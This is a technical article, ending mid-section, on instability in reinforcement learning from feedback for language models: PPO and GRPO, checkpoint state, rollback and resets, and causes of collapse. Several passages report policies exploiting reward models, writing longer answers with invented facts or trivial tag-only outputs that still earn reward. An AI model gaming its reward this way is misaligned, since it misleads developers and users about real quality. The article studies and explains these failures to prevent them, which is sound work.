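# Training instability, checkpoint rollback and optimizer resets in reinforcement learning from feedback

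## How feedback trains a language model, and what a checkpoint stores

Reinforcement learning from feedback is a late stage in training large language models. A model that has already learned to predict text writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that highly rated responses become more likely. The ratings can come from people, from a second model trained to predict people's preferences, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Developers use this stage to make models follow instructions and to improve them at mathematics, programming and tool use.

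Training on a model's own output is less stable than training on a fixed body of text. A harmful update changes the model's next responses, and the following update trains on those responses. Some runs recover, and others collapse. Engineers then return to an earlier saved copy, reset the optimizer's state, or change the reference model that keeps the trained model near its starting point. The effect of each remedy depends on which quantities the run keeps in memory and which of those it saves to disk.

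### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm behind much reinforcement learning from feedback, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, PPO needs four networks at once: the policy, a reward model, a reference policy and a critic (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*).

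Each step starts with sampling, in which the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training system records the probability the policy gave each token. The reward model then scores each finished response. This model is a language model whose output layer produces a single number. It was trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt to give the higher number to the response people preferred.

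The score alone would let the policy drift towards any text that the reward model happens to overrate. The system therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for departing from the reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. For each token the reward becomes

$$r_t = R_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

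Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the response so far, $a_t$ is the next token, $R_t$ is the reward model's score (zero until the last token) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.04$, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.6 and the reference policy 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.04 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.028. The average of these log-ratios over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which gives the penalty its name. According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from settling early on one kind of response and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

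The system next works out how much better each token did than expected, its advantage. The critic, a network about as large as the policy, supplies the expectation: $V(s_t)$ is its prediction of the reward still to come. The difference between what the critic predicted before a token and what it predicts after it, plus any reward in between, is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The usual estimate adds up these differences over the rest of the response, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per token:

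$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 in language-model training. The choice of $\lambda$ matters more. At 0, the estimate is only as accurate as the critic, and at 1 it depends on the rewards of the sampled responses, which vary widely from sample to sample.

The last part of the step changes the weights. Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first of them the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. The importance ratio $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ corrects for the mismatch, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ standing for the policy at the time of sampling. PPO then maximizes a clipped objective:

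$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the tokens in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is the width of the clipping range, for which Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2. With that value, once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 1.2 times as likely as it was, its term becomes constant and contributes no gradient. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum keeps the gradient when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so the optimizer can still correct a token with a negative advantage that has become more likely. Clipping only removes a token's own gradient, so its ratio can still move well outside the range when gradients from other tokens change the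 shared weights.

On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. A version with an adaptive penalty scored at most 0.74 in the same tests. Its penalty coefficient $\beta$ halves when an update moves the policy much less than a target distance and doubles when it moves much more.

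Clipping limits the incentive to move away from the policy that generated the current batch, whereas the KL penalty discourages moving away from a frozen reference policy. The denominator of the importance ratio is updated with every batch, so the policy can move any distance from its starting point in small clipped steps, and only the KL penalty penalizes that total change.

### GRPO: a group average in place of the critic

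A critic of the policy's own size costs a lot of memory, and it is hard to train when a single score arrives at the end of a long response. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

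Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, while $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards in the group. If two of eight responses are correct and correctness earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response shares that value. The rest of the objective follows PPO, except that the KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the objective itself:

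$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\left(c_{i,t} - \beta\, d_{i,t}\right)\right], \qquad c_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $c_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of that response, and $d_{i,t}$ is the policy's divergence from the reference policy at that token. The original work estimates this divergence as $u - \log u - 1$, which is never negative, where $u$ is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. It used 64 responses per prompt, $\beta = 0.04$ and one update per batch of samples.

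If every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a run on software-engineering tasks that had to collect an average of 1,393 responses per step to obtain about 1,026 that could be used for training.

*DeepSeekMath* paired GRPO with a learned reward model, but most later users of GRPO replaced the reward model with an automatic checker that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs a program's tests. Many of them also set $\beta$ to zero, as Lambert notes, which removes the reference policy from the run. Much of the 2025 and 2026 evidence on collapse and recovery comes from such runs, and only parts of it carry over to PPO with a reward model. Both algorithms sample from their own policy, weight tokens by importance ratios, clip those ratios, and pass the gradient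 to the same optimizers, so findings about those parts should transfer, though not always at the same numerical settings. Findings about the advantage estimate don't carry over in the same way, because PPO's critic can be wrong or no longer match the policy, while GRPO loses its signal when all the rewards in a group are equal. The rewards also differ. A policy can sometimes exploit a checker, but a reward model is always an approximation, and its errors grow as responses become less like the ones it was trained on. Runs with $\beta = 0$ also provide no evidence about updating the reference policy, because they don't have one.

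### What a full training state contains

To continue a run as though nothing had happened, the training system needs much more than the policy's weights.

| Part of the state | What it holds | Effect of resuming without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | The model itself | No run to resume |
| Critic weights (PPO only) | Learned predictions of future reward | Advantages come from an untrained or mismatched critic |
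| Reference policy (if $\beta > 0$) | The frozen copy behind the KL penalty | The penalty measures distance from the wrong model |
| Optimizer state | Adam's running averages of gradients and squared gradients, and its step counter | The next updates change in size and direction |
| Learning-rate schedule | The current position on a planned curve | Steps become too large or too small |
| KL coefficient | The present value of $\beta$, where a rule or an engineer has altered it | The objective itself changes |
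| Random seeds | The current states of the generators behind sampling and shuffling | The policy writes different responses |
| Position in the data | Which prompts the run has used | Prompts repeat or drop out |
| Queued samples | Responses, finished or partial, that await an update | The policy must write them again, perhaps with other weights |

The Adam optimizer stores two numbers for every weight. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which analyses how large models save their state, finds that these numbers make up most of a checkpoint and are needed to restart training. Yao and He used an optimizer that stores only one number for most weights, but their checkpoint for resuming training was still 923 GB, compared with about 225 GB for the reduced-precision weights they export for serving and evaluation. They saved a full checkpoint every 15 steps, or more than five hours apart at 22 minutes a step.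 Resuming from one of these checkpoints reproduced the next step of the live run.

Ordinary libraries do not save everything in the table. OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing*, the documentation page of an open-source library for this kind of training, lists four items: model weights, the state of the optimizer and learning-rate schedule, progress through the dataset, and, optionally, a deployment-ready copy of the model. A separate setting adds the critic. The list includes neither random-number states nor queued samples. Users short of disk space can turn off the resumable checkpoints and keep only the deployment copies, but then they cannot recover training progress. They can also cap the number of checkpoints, in which case the library deletes the oldest ones and users can no longer roll back to them.

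Experiments that depend on exact continuation save more state. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of whether models report their own failed answers, restored the weights, Adam's averages, the schedule and step count, the position in the data and four random-number states. Continuations with the same key for future sampling matched bit for bit, even on different machines, while different keys led to different models. *PAST* (2026), which describes a method for training a model on its own responses, also stores the random state of the sampling software and records the versions of the tokenizer, prompt template and answer checker. It discards unfinished responses and resumes at the start of the next sampling phase.

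A run's state also includes any settings changed while it is running. In *AutoRL* (2026), AI agents manage training runs and can change the KL settings or the loss mid-run. Each new control file completely replaces the last one, so a file that omits an earlier change silently undoes it. The system also records the parent run and checkpoint from which each resumed run started. A run resumed from step 100 inherits its parent's history up to that step, and the system keeps the rest of the parent's history as a record of an abandoned branch.

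### Recovery, rollback and resets

Instability and collapse affect the parts of the state that training updates, and leave the reference policy unchanged. In an unstable stretch, the weights and the optimizer's averages change abruptly, and the loss, the size of the gradient or the KL divergence jumps, but the run may recover without intervention. Collapse is a fall in reward, accuracy or coherence that persists unless someone intervenes. The damage is then in the weights, which also generate the next samples, and the optimizer's averages may still include the gradients that caused it.

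A rollback abandons recent updates and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. A full rollback restores every saved part of the training state. An optimizer reset keeps the weights and resets some or all of the optimizer state to zero. A reference reset keeps both the weights and the optimizer state but replaces the reference policy with a more recent copy of the trained policy, so the KL penalty restarts from zero. *DeepSeekMath* includes such a reset in its iterative version of GRPO, which copies the current policy into the reference at the start of every round.

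These interventions overlap. An engineer who rolls back to a checkpoint that holds only weights also resets the optimizer, even if unintentionally, and either change could have contributed to a later improvement. An engineer who rolls back past a reference reset must also restore the old reference policy. Otherwise, the penalty pulls the restored policy towards a model from the part of the run that the engineer meant to discard. Developers also reset optimizers when nothing has failed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes such a reset for the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. Halfway through pretraining (the earlier stage, on fixed text), the developers switched to a new mixture of data. They kept the weights, discarded the optimizer state, and raised the learning rate from near zero to its former peak over 1,000 steps.

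Hardware failures also stop runs, and recovering from them is often called "rollback" too. That recovery is meant to preserve the run, ideally producing the model that would have emerged without the fault, whereas rollback after a collapse is meant to change the run's course. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate topics, training recovery and learning stability.

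*RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every step, which is practical because a step of reinforcement learning lasts minutes or hours and the save interrupts it for less than five seconds. When a training machine fails, the machines that generate responses keep their work, and the restored trainer holds the same weights as they do. In tests with one injected fault in every tenth of a run, the system spent over 80% of its time on useful training, against 60% for an existing system that restarts the entire job. The system described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses the simpler method of restarting the whole job from the previous checkpoint when a trainer fails. When a generating machine fails, the system begins that machine's interrupted responses again from the prompt.

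*K2-Horizon* distinguishes restarts from rollbacks by how far back training goes instead of why. A return to the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back, is a restart, and a return to any earlier checkpoint is a rollback. A restart can therefore follow either a machine failure or a spike in the loss. The developers rolled back the largest model 40 times, 35 of them after a spike.

One of those episodes shows why restoring a checkpoint exactly, as hardware recovery requires, can fail to fix instability. At about step 199,555, the loss rose from roughly 0.9 to roughly 18. The engineers first restarted training from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at almost the same place in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538. The run passed that point only after they went back to step 196,000, and new spikes then appeared a few hundred steps later.

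## How PPO-style training collapses

A rollback helps only if it returns to a checkpoint from before the damage began, which is often earlier than the reward curve suggests. A run can fail because of its rewards, its advantage estimates or the size of its updates, and one fault often causes another. Most of these faults are visible in the logs before the reward falls, sometimes dozens of steps before.

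### Exploitation of the reward model

A reward model is less accurate on responses unlike those in its training data, so its errors grow along with the reward as the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Zheng and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it pattern collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with ordinary PPO on prompts that tested helpfulness and harmlessness. The loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 saw a matching improvement in the responses. The KL divergence from the reference policy, the length of the responses and their perplexity all changed markedly when the reward stopped matching human judgement. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the policy gives its own text a high probability. The collapsed policy wrote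 uniformly longer responses with lower perplexity.

The reward models had errors that a policy could exploit in this way. Where their scores differed most from human choices, the Chinese reward model favoured longer answers that contained invented facts, and the English one gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the usual remedies separately. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Normalizing and clipping the rewards steadied the run for a time, but the warning measurements kept rising slowly, which suggested that the change had only delayed the collapse. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on loss of entropy (the variety of the policy's choices) gave lasting stability, and the entropy version was very sensitive to its settings. Anthropic had earlier found no significant effect with a KL coefficient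 of 0.001, but Zheng and colleagues used 0.05, and this fiftyfold difference could explain the disagreement.

The resulting recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips rewards using running statistics and adds the KL penalty. It trains the critic alone before the policy starts to change, clips the critic's loss, caps the gradient's size and keeps only a small store of samples. It also mixes in ordinary pretraining text to protect the model's general language ability. A PPO-max run stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred the trained model in 62% of comparisons and its supervised starting point in 5%. The tests of single remedies were shorter runs on part of the data, so they are better evidence of what delays a collapse than of what prevents one. The 10,000-step run used all the remedies in PPO-max together, so it does not show which ones are necessary.

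A more accurate reward model addresses the cause of the problem. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and kept everything else the same. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer responses. With the largest, response length was much more stable, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, ended about 3% higher. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often caused instability or collapse, so the researchers took the prompts for reinforcement learning from that data.

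PPO can be unstable even without a learned reward. In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) reported unstable PPO runs on text-based mazes and word games, where the game itself determined the reward. In response, they tuned the KL coefficient and added a loss that kept the policy close to example games.

### Runaway response length

A policy can easily exploit length, and the way a run averages its loss can make responses grow faster. Suppose a batch holds one response of 100 tokens and one of 900. Averaging over all tokens in the batch (token-level loss) gives the long response 90% of the weight, while averaging within each response first (sequence-level loss) gives each response half. A long response with an inflated reward therefore has much more influence under token-level loss. The first sign of this problem is a rise in average response length, which can happen while reward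 and loss still look healthy.

Wang and colleagues found that switching to the sequence-level loss suppressed this growth in runs that showed signs of early collapse. Their second stabilizer, reward shaping, normalizes the rewards within each group and passes them through a tanh function, which limits the effect of outliers by keeping rewards between −1 and 1. They added the two changes one after the other to a run with the 7-billion-parameter reward model. ArenaHard is a benchmark of open-ended user requests, and its style-controlled score discounts features such as length and formatting.

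| Run with the 7B reward model | Step of best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| Sequence-level loss and reward shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

The steps mark the best checkpoint before each run collapsed, so the collapses came later. All three runs had a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, although Wang and colleagues also recommend adding one when a run collapses early. Reward shaping allowed the longest useful run and the highest plain ArenaHard score, but the style-controlled score and the mathematics score both fell, so part of the ArenaHard gain probably came from style.

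With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a newer 8-billion-parameter policy, training did not need these stabilizers. A run with no KL penalty, no reward shaping and a token-level loss scored 91.04 on ArenaHard, compared with 90.03 for a run with all three stabilizers. Wang and colleagues conclude that engineers should reserve such techniques for runs that show signs of instability.

### Critic error in long responses

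In PPO, a bad critic can cause the opposite length problem. Engineers often start the critic from the reward model's weights, since both networks produce a single number for a piece of text. But the reward model learned to score finished responses. *VAPO* (2025) points out that it tends to give incomplete responses low scores, whereas a critic should predict the final reward from partial text. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the response goes on. Each difference $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ is positive, and the advantage estimate adds these differences up, so tokens look better than expected whatever their quality. This surplus shrinks near the end of the response, where fewer differences remain, which favours early tokens over late ones.

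Training should correct the critic, but in a long response very little of the final reward reaches the early tokens, because the signal is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each token it passes back through. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places from the end receives 0.6% of the signal, and one 1,000 places from the end receives practically nothing. The critic then learns almost entirely from its own biased predictions.

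*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that PPO with this starting point failed on tasks that need long chains of written reasoning. The first sign was a drop in response length, and accuracy on AIME problems fell with it. The paper treats the shorter responses as the root cause of the lost accuracy, because length and accuracy usually go together in such tasks. This inference rests on a correlation, and the biased advantages could have caused both declines.

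Zheng and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion about chat models. Their results were similar whether the critic started from the reward model or the supervised chat model, and training the critic in advance mainly steadied the early steps. The two findings are compatible because the bias accumulates and the reward signal fades over the length of a response, and chat responses are usually much shorter than reasoning traces.

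### Outlier advantages after normalization

GRPO has no critic, but it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes it unstable when nearly all of the rewards are the same. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2025) reports this problem in training a vision-language model to pick the better of two responses. Late in training, the model chose correctly most of the time. If 255 responses in a batch earn 1 and one earns 0, the mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation is 0.062. The failure then receives an advantage of about −16, and each success receives about +0.06.

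A lone failure among $n$ responses receives an advantage of $-\sqrt{n-1}$, so the danger depends on how many responses the algorithm normalizes together. Zhang and colleagues started from REINFORCE++, a critic-free relative of PPO that normalizes over the whole batch. In a GRPO group of eight, a lone failure's advantage cannot fall below −2.65. The average and standard deviation of the advantages cannot be used to detect such outliers, because normalization fixes them at 0 and 1. The largest absolute advantage in each batch is the quantity to log.

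Their remedy sets every advantage beyond three standard deviations to zero. In the example, this stabilizes the run by discarding the only mistake in the batch, which is also the most informative response.

In small groups, normalization can also turn a trivial difference in reward into a full-sized difference in advantage. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studied GRPO runs that also penalize long responses. Suppose that all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, and that the length penalty gives four of them a reward of −0.010 and the other four −0.011. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as if half of the answers had been correct. The update then pushes the policy at full strength towards shorter wrong answers. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 on wrong answers was enough to trigger collapse. The paper describes the advantages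 as diverging to infinity, but in a group of $n$ responses they cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, so the harm must come from many ordinary-sized updates that reward a meaningless difference. Removing the penalty on wrong answers did not remove the risk entirely, because the same thing can happen among correct answers once their lengths are nearly equal.

### Large policy steps that clipping does not stop

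PPO's clipping is one-sided. If a token has an advantage of −1 and its probability has risen tenfold since sampling, its importance ratio is 10. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the unclipped term is 10 × (−1) = −10 and the clipped term is 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2. PPO takes the minimum, −10, whose gradient is −10 times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The size of this multiplier grows with the ratio, without limit. With an advantage of +1, clipping would cap the term at 1.2.

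PPO does not clip the loss when a token with a negative advantage has become more likely. This lets the optimizer correct the token, but the correction can be far too large. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token whose log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1 (a probability of about 0.00005 to 0.90). The ratio of its new probability to its old one is about 19,930. With an advantage of −1, the token therefore contributes about 19,930 to the loss, while another token in the batch contributes 1.1. A cap on the overall gradient, such as the one in PPO-max, limits how far the weights move, but this token still determines most of the direction.

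Dual clipping closes the gap with a second limit that applies only when the advantage is negative:

$$L^{\text{dual}} = \max\left(\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right),\ c\,\hat{A}_t\right), \qquad \hat{A}_t < 0$$

With $c = 3$, the token above contributes max(−10, −3) = −3, which is constant, so its gradient is zero. The table shows the effect at other ratios, again for an advantage of −1.

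| Importance ratio | PPO term | Multiplier on the gradient | Dual-clip term | Multiplier on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 | −3 | 0 |
| 19,930 | −19,930 | −19,930 | −3 | 0 |

The price is that a bad token whose ratio has passed 3 no longer receives any correction of its own.

*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large importance ratios cause collapse. It trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on reasoning questions with ten methods, all using the same batch size and learning rate, eight responses per prompt, and no penalty for diverging from the reference policy. GRPO, REINFORCE++, RLOO (another critic-free method) and GRPO without clipping all collapsed partway through training, and their importance ratios fluctuated wildly. GRPO stayed stable when it was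 given dual clipping at 3, and also when it was given a "policy drift" term, which penalizes the current policy's KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch. Each of these two runs added only one component to GRPO, so they are good evidence that extreme ratios caused the collapse in this setting.

The other four methods leave the ratio out of the gradient. CPGD, the paper's proposed method, replaces the ratio in the objective with its logarithm, so a token with advantage −1 and ratio 10 has a multiplier of −1 instead of −10. It keeps both clipping and the drift penalty. All four methods had stable curves, but the two without clipping failed in a different way. Their responses shrank to trivial outputs, such as a lone tag that opens the reasoning section, which earned the reward for correct formatting. The matching versions with clipping avoided this, even though clipping affected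 only about 1% of the ratios. A low clipping rate therefore does not mean that clipping has no effect. The largest ratio in each batch is a better warning sign, because the few tokens that matter can be lost in the average.

Zhang and colleagues used a looser limit. They restrict the logarithm of the ratio so that the ratio stays between 0.001 and 1,000. This prevents numerical overflow and removes the gradient beyond those bounds, but a ratio of 900 still multiplies the gradient by 900. Their unmodified REINFORCE++ run collapsed at around step 150, when the loss became undefined, the responses grew to the maximum length, and the text was garbled. The run with both this limit and a filter for outlier advantages reached 71.92% on a test of judging responses, up from 64.80% before reinforcement learning. Removing only the filter reduced the score to 68.96%, and removing only the ratio limit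 reduced it to 67.36%. Both of these runs still finished with usable models, so either protection alone was enough to prevent outright collapse, and the experiment does not establish which of the two numerical faults caused the original collapse.

Training can also collapse without large ratios. Wang and colleagues' standard recipe takes one gradient step per batch so, apart from small differences between the sampling and training software, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never acts. If their early runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model followed this recipe, as the rest of their training did, noisy rewards alone were enough to make those runs collapse.

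### Loss of entropy

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. An even choice among ten tokens has an entropy of 2.30, and a 99-to-1 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.06. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes rewarded responses more likely and the alternatives less likely. When entropy falls too far, the responses to a prompt become near copies of one another and earn the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

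*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a collapse in the fifth round of an iterated training process. By the fourth round, the training reward had already risen from 0.24 to 0.66 while scores on outside tasks collapsed. In the fifth round, entropy dropped to 0.69 by step 4, which gave sixteen steps' warning before a single very large update at step 20 moved the policy far from the reference policy. From step 21 to step 70, the four responses to each prompt were almost identical, the policy's loss was exactly zero, and the size of the gradient was about 0.003, compared with about 0.15 before. Over the same steps, the KL term in the loss fell from 0.74 to 0.055, which would have looked like a recovery on a KL chart alone. It fell because the KL penalty was the only force still acting on the policy, and it pulled the policy back towards the reference.

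Entropy can also rise too far. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks at three temperatures. The higher temperatures gave better accuracy than 0.6 but risked an "entropy explosion", in which the policy's choices become more and more random. An alarm triggered only by falling entropy would not detect this.

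### Competing explanations of GRPO collapse

Collapse typically comes with rising entropy in search agents, models that write search queries, read the results and then answer a question. GRPO runs on this task collapse so often that several research groups have tried to explain why, and their explanations differ.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trace the collapse to what they call lazy likelihood displacement. An update should make correct responses more likely. For a correct response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the change is

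$$\Delta = \ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

and displacement occurs when $\Delta$ is close to zero or negative. GRPO can cause this because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. A wrong response often begins with a good search query and goes wrong only later, but the penalty covers the query as well. If correct responses begin with similar queries, their probability falls too. The effect is strongest when the wrong response was unlikely to begin with, because improbable tokens produce larger gradients.

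In a 3-billion-parameter model, the likelihood of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120 it declined slowly, although the reward was still rising and the gradient looked normal. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradient exploded and the reward began to fall. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses started with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Entropy climbed slowly and then surged before the collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches barely changed. The first sign of collapse was therefore the decline in the likelihood of correct responses, which few training systems plot.

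Two experiments by Deng and colleagues support this account. In the first, they took the model at various stages of training, applied a single GRPO update for one question, and measured how the likelihood of that question's correct responses changed. They restored the weights before testing the next question. Between steps 120 and 140, the likelihood fell for more than half of the questions. In the second, they added a penalty that applies only when a query or answer from a response with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely, and varied only its strength. The run collapsed near step 200 without the penalty and near step 220 with a strength of 0.01. With a strength of 0.2 it did not collapse, and its average score across seven question-answering datasets was 0.441, compared with 0.336 for the best checkpoint of an ordinary GRPO run.

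The second experiment shows that preventing the fall in likelihood prevents the collapse, but it does not prove that the fall causes the collapse. The penalty also limits the policy's movement in general, much like the drift penalty that Liu and colleagues tested, so it might suppress a collapse that had another cause.

*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) starts from the same observation, that GRPO penalizes many good steps in search agents, but attributes collapse to a lasting imbalance between negative and positive advantages. Most wrong responses are still written in normal language. If training repeatedly pushes the policy away from them, with too few correct responses to pull it back, the policy loses the ability to write coherent text. The evidence is an association between the decline in language and four logged signals: entropy, the probabilities of sampled tokens,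 perplexity, and the ratio of negative to positive advantages. This association is as consistent with likelihood displacement as it is with the imbalance.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) attributes collapse to the way GRPO uses the importance ratio. When a token with a negative advantage becomes very unlikely, the policy would almost never reach the tokens that followed it. Suppose that token's ratio has fallen to 0.001 and the later tokens have ratios near 1. Correcting for the whole preceding text would shrink the later updates about a thousandfold, but GRPO uses each token's own ratio and leaves them at full size. In test runs with the clipping range widened to between 0 and 5, masking the very unlikely tokens (removing them from the loss) did not prevent collapse, but masking the tokens after them did. This experiment separates the two possible causes more clearly than any other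 in this literature, but because the clipping range was unusually wide, it is uncertain how often the problem makes ordinary runs collapse.

Dual clipping, which Liu and colleagues used to stop a collapse, limits tokens whose ratios are too high, so it would not affect the tokens in the masking test, whose ratios are unremarkable. Both faults can exist, since the experiments used different clipping ranges and training setups. Deng and colleagues also trained search agents with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one ratio for the whole response, and training collapsed as well. Replacing the token-level ratio was therefore not enough to prevent collapse in that setting, though GSPO's ratio is not the same as a correction for the preceding text.

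A fourth explanation is that the training-inference mismatch causes collapse. Deng and colleagues object that PPO stays comparatively stable on the same search tasks, which we would not expect if the sampling software were the cause. This shows that a mismatch is not sufficient to cause collapse. It could still trigger collapse in a GRPO run, because GRPO lacks the critic that lets PPO give different advantages to a good query and the bad answer that follows it.

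## Collapse from mismatched probabilities and stale samples

Most reinforcement learning systems run two programs on the same policy. A sampling program, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates responses quickly, and a training program, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical, a difference called the training-inference mismatch. Staleness is a separate problem that arises when the sampling program is using an older copy of the weights. In both cases, the policy trains on responses that a slightly different policy generated.

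### Why the two programs disagree

Computers round the result of each operation, so a long sum depends on the order of its terms. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore leaves 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to two sources of such rounding differences. The training and inference programs use different kernels (the routines that run on a GPU), and even a single kernel can change the order of its additions when the batch size changes.

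Some systems also sample in FP8, an 8-bit format, while training in BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that this makes the discrepancy worse as mixture-of-experts models get larger, and that using FP8 for both sampling and training effectively removes the part caused by the lower precision.

The differences are usually tiny. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", the two programs gave nearly the same probabilities for most of the tokens. But where "that" was the most likely token in the sampling program, the training program gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference in each batch was small, but the largest was close to 1.0 in log-probability, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

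Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of error. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny change in the router's scores can select different ones. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Between the two programs, 9.87% of the logits differed by more than 0.5 in a mixture-of-experts model, compared with 0.003% in a dense model, which has no experts to choose between. The programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the mixture-of-experts model's 24 layers, and the logits differed more when the programs disagreed in more layers. Rounding explained the many small differences, and routing disagreement amplified the large ones. Routing disagreement at the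 same position is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 4.5% of logits still differed by more than 0.5 where all the experts matched, although disagreements earlier in the response could account for some of these.

The same error in the logits has very different effects on different tokens. Let $p$ be the training program's probability for a sampled token, $q$ the sampling program's, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between their log-odds. Then the mismatch ratio is

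$$k = \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

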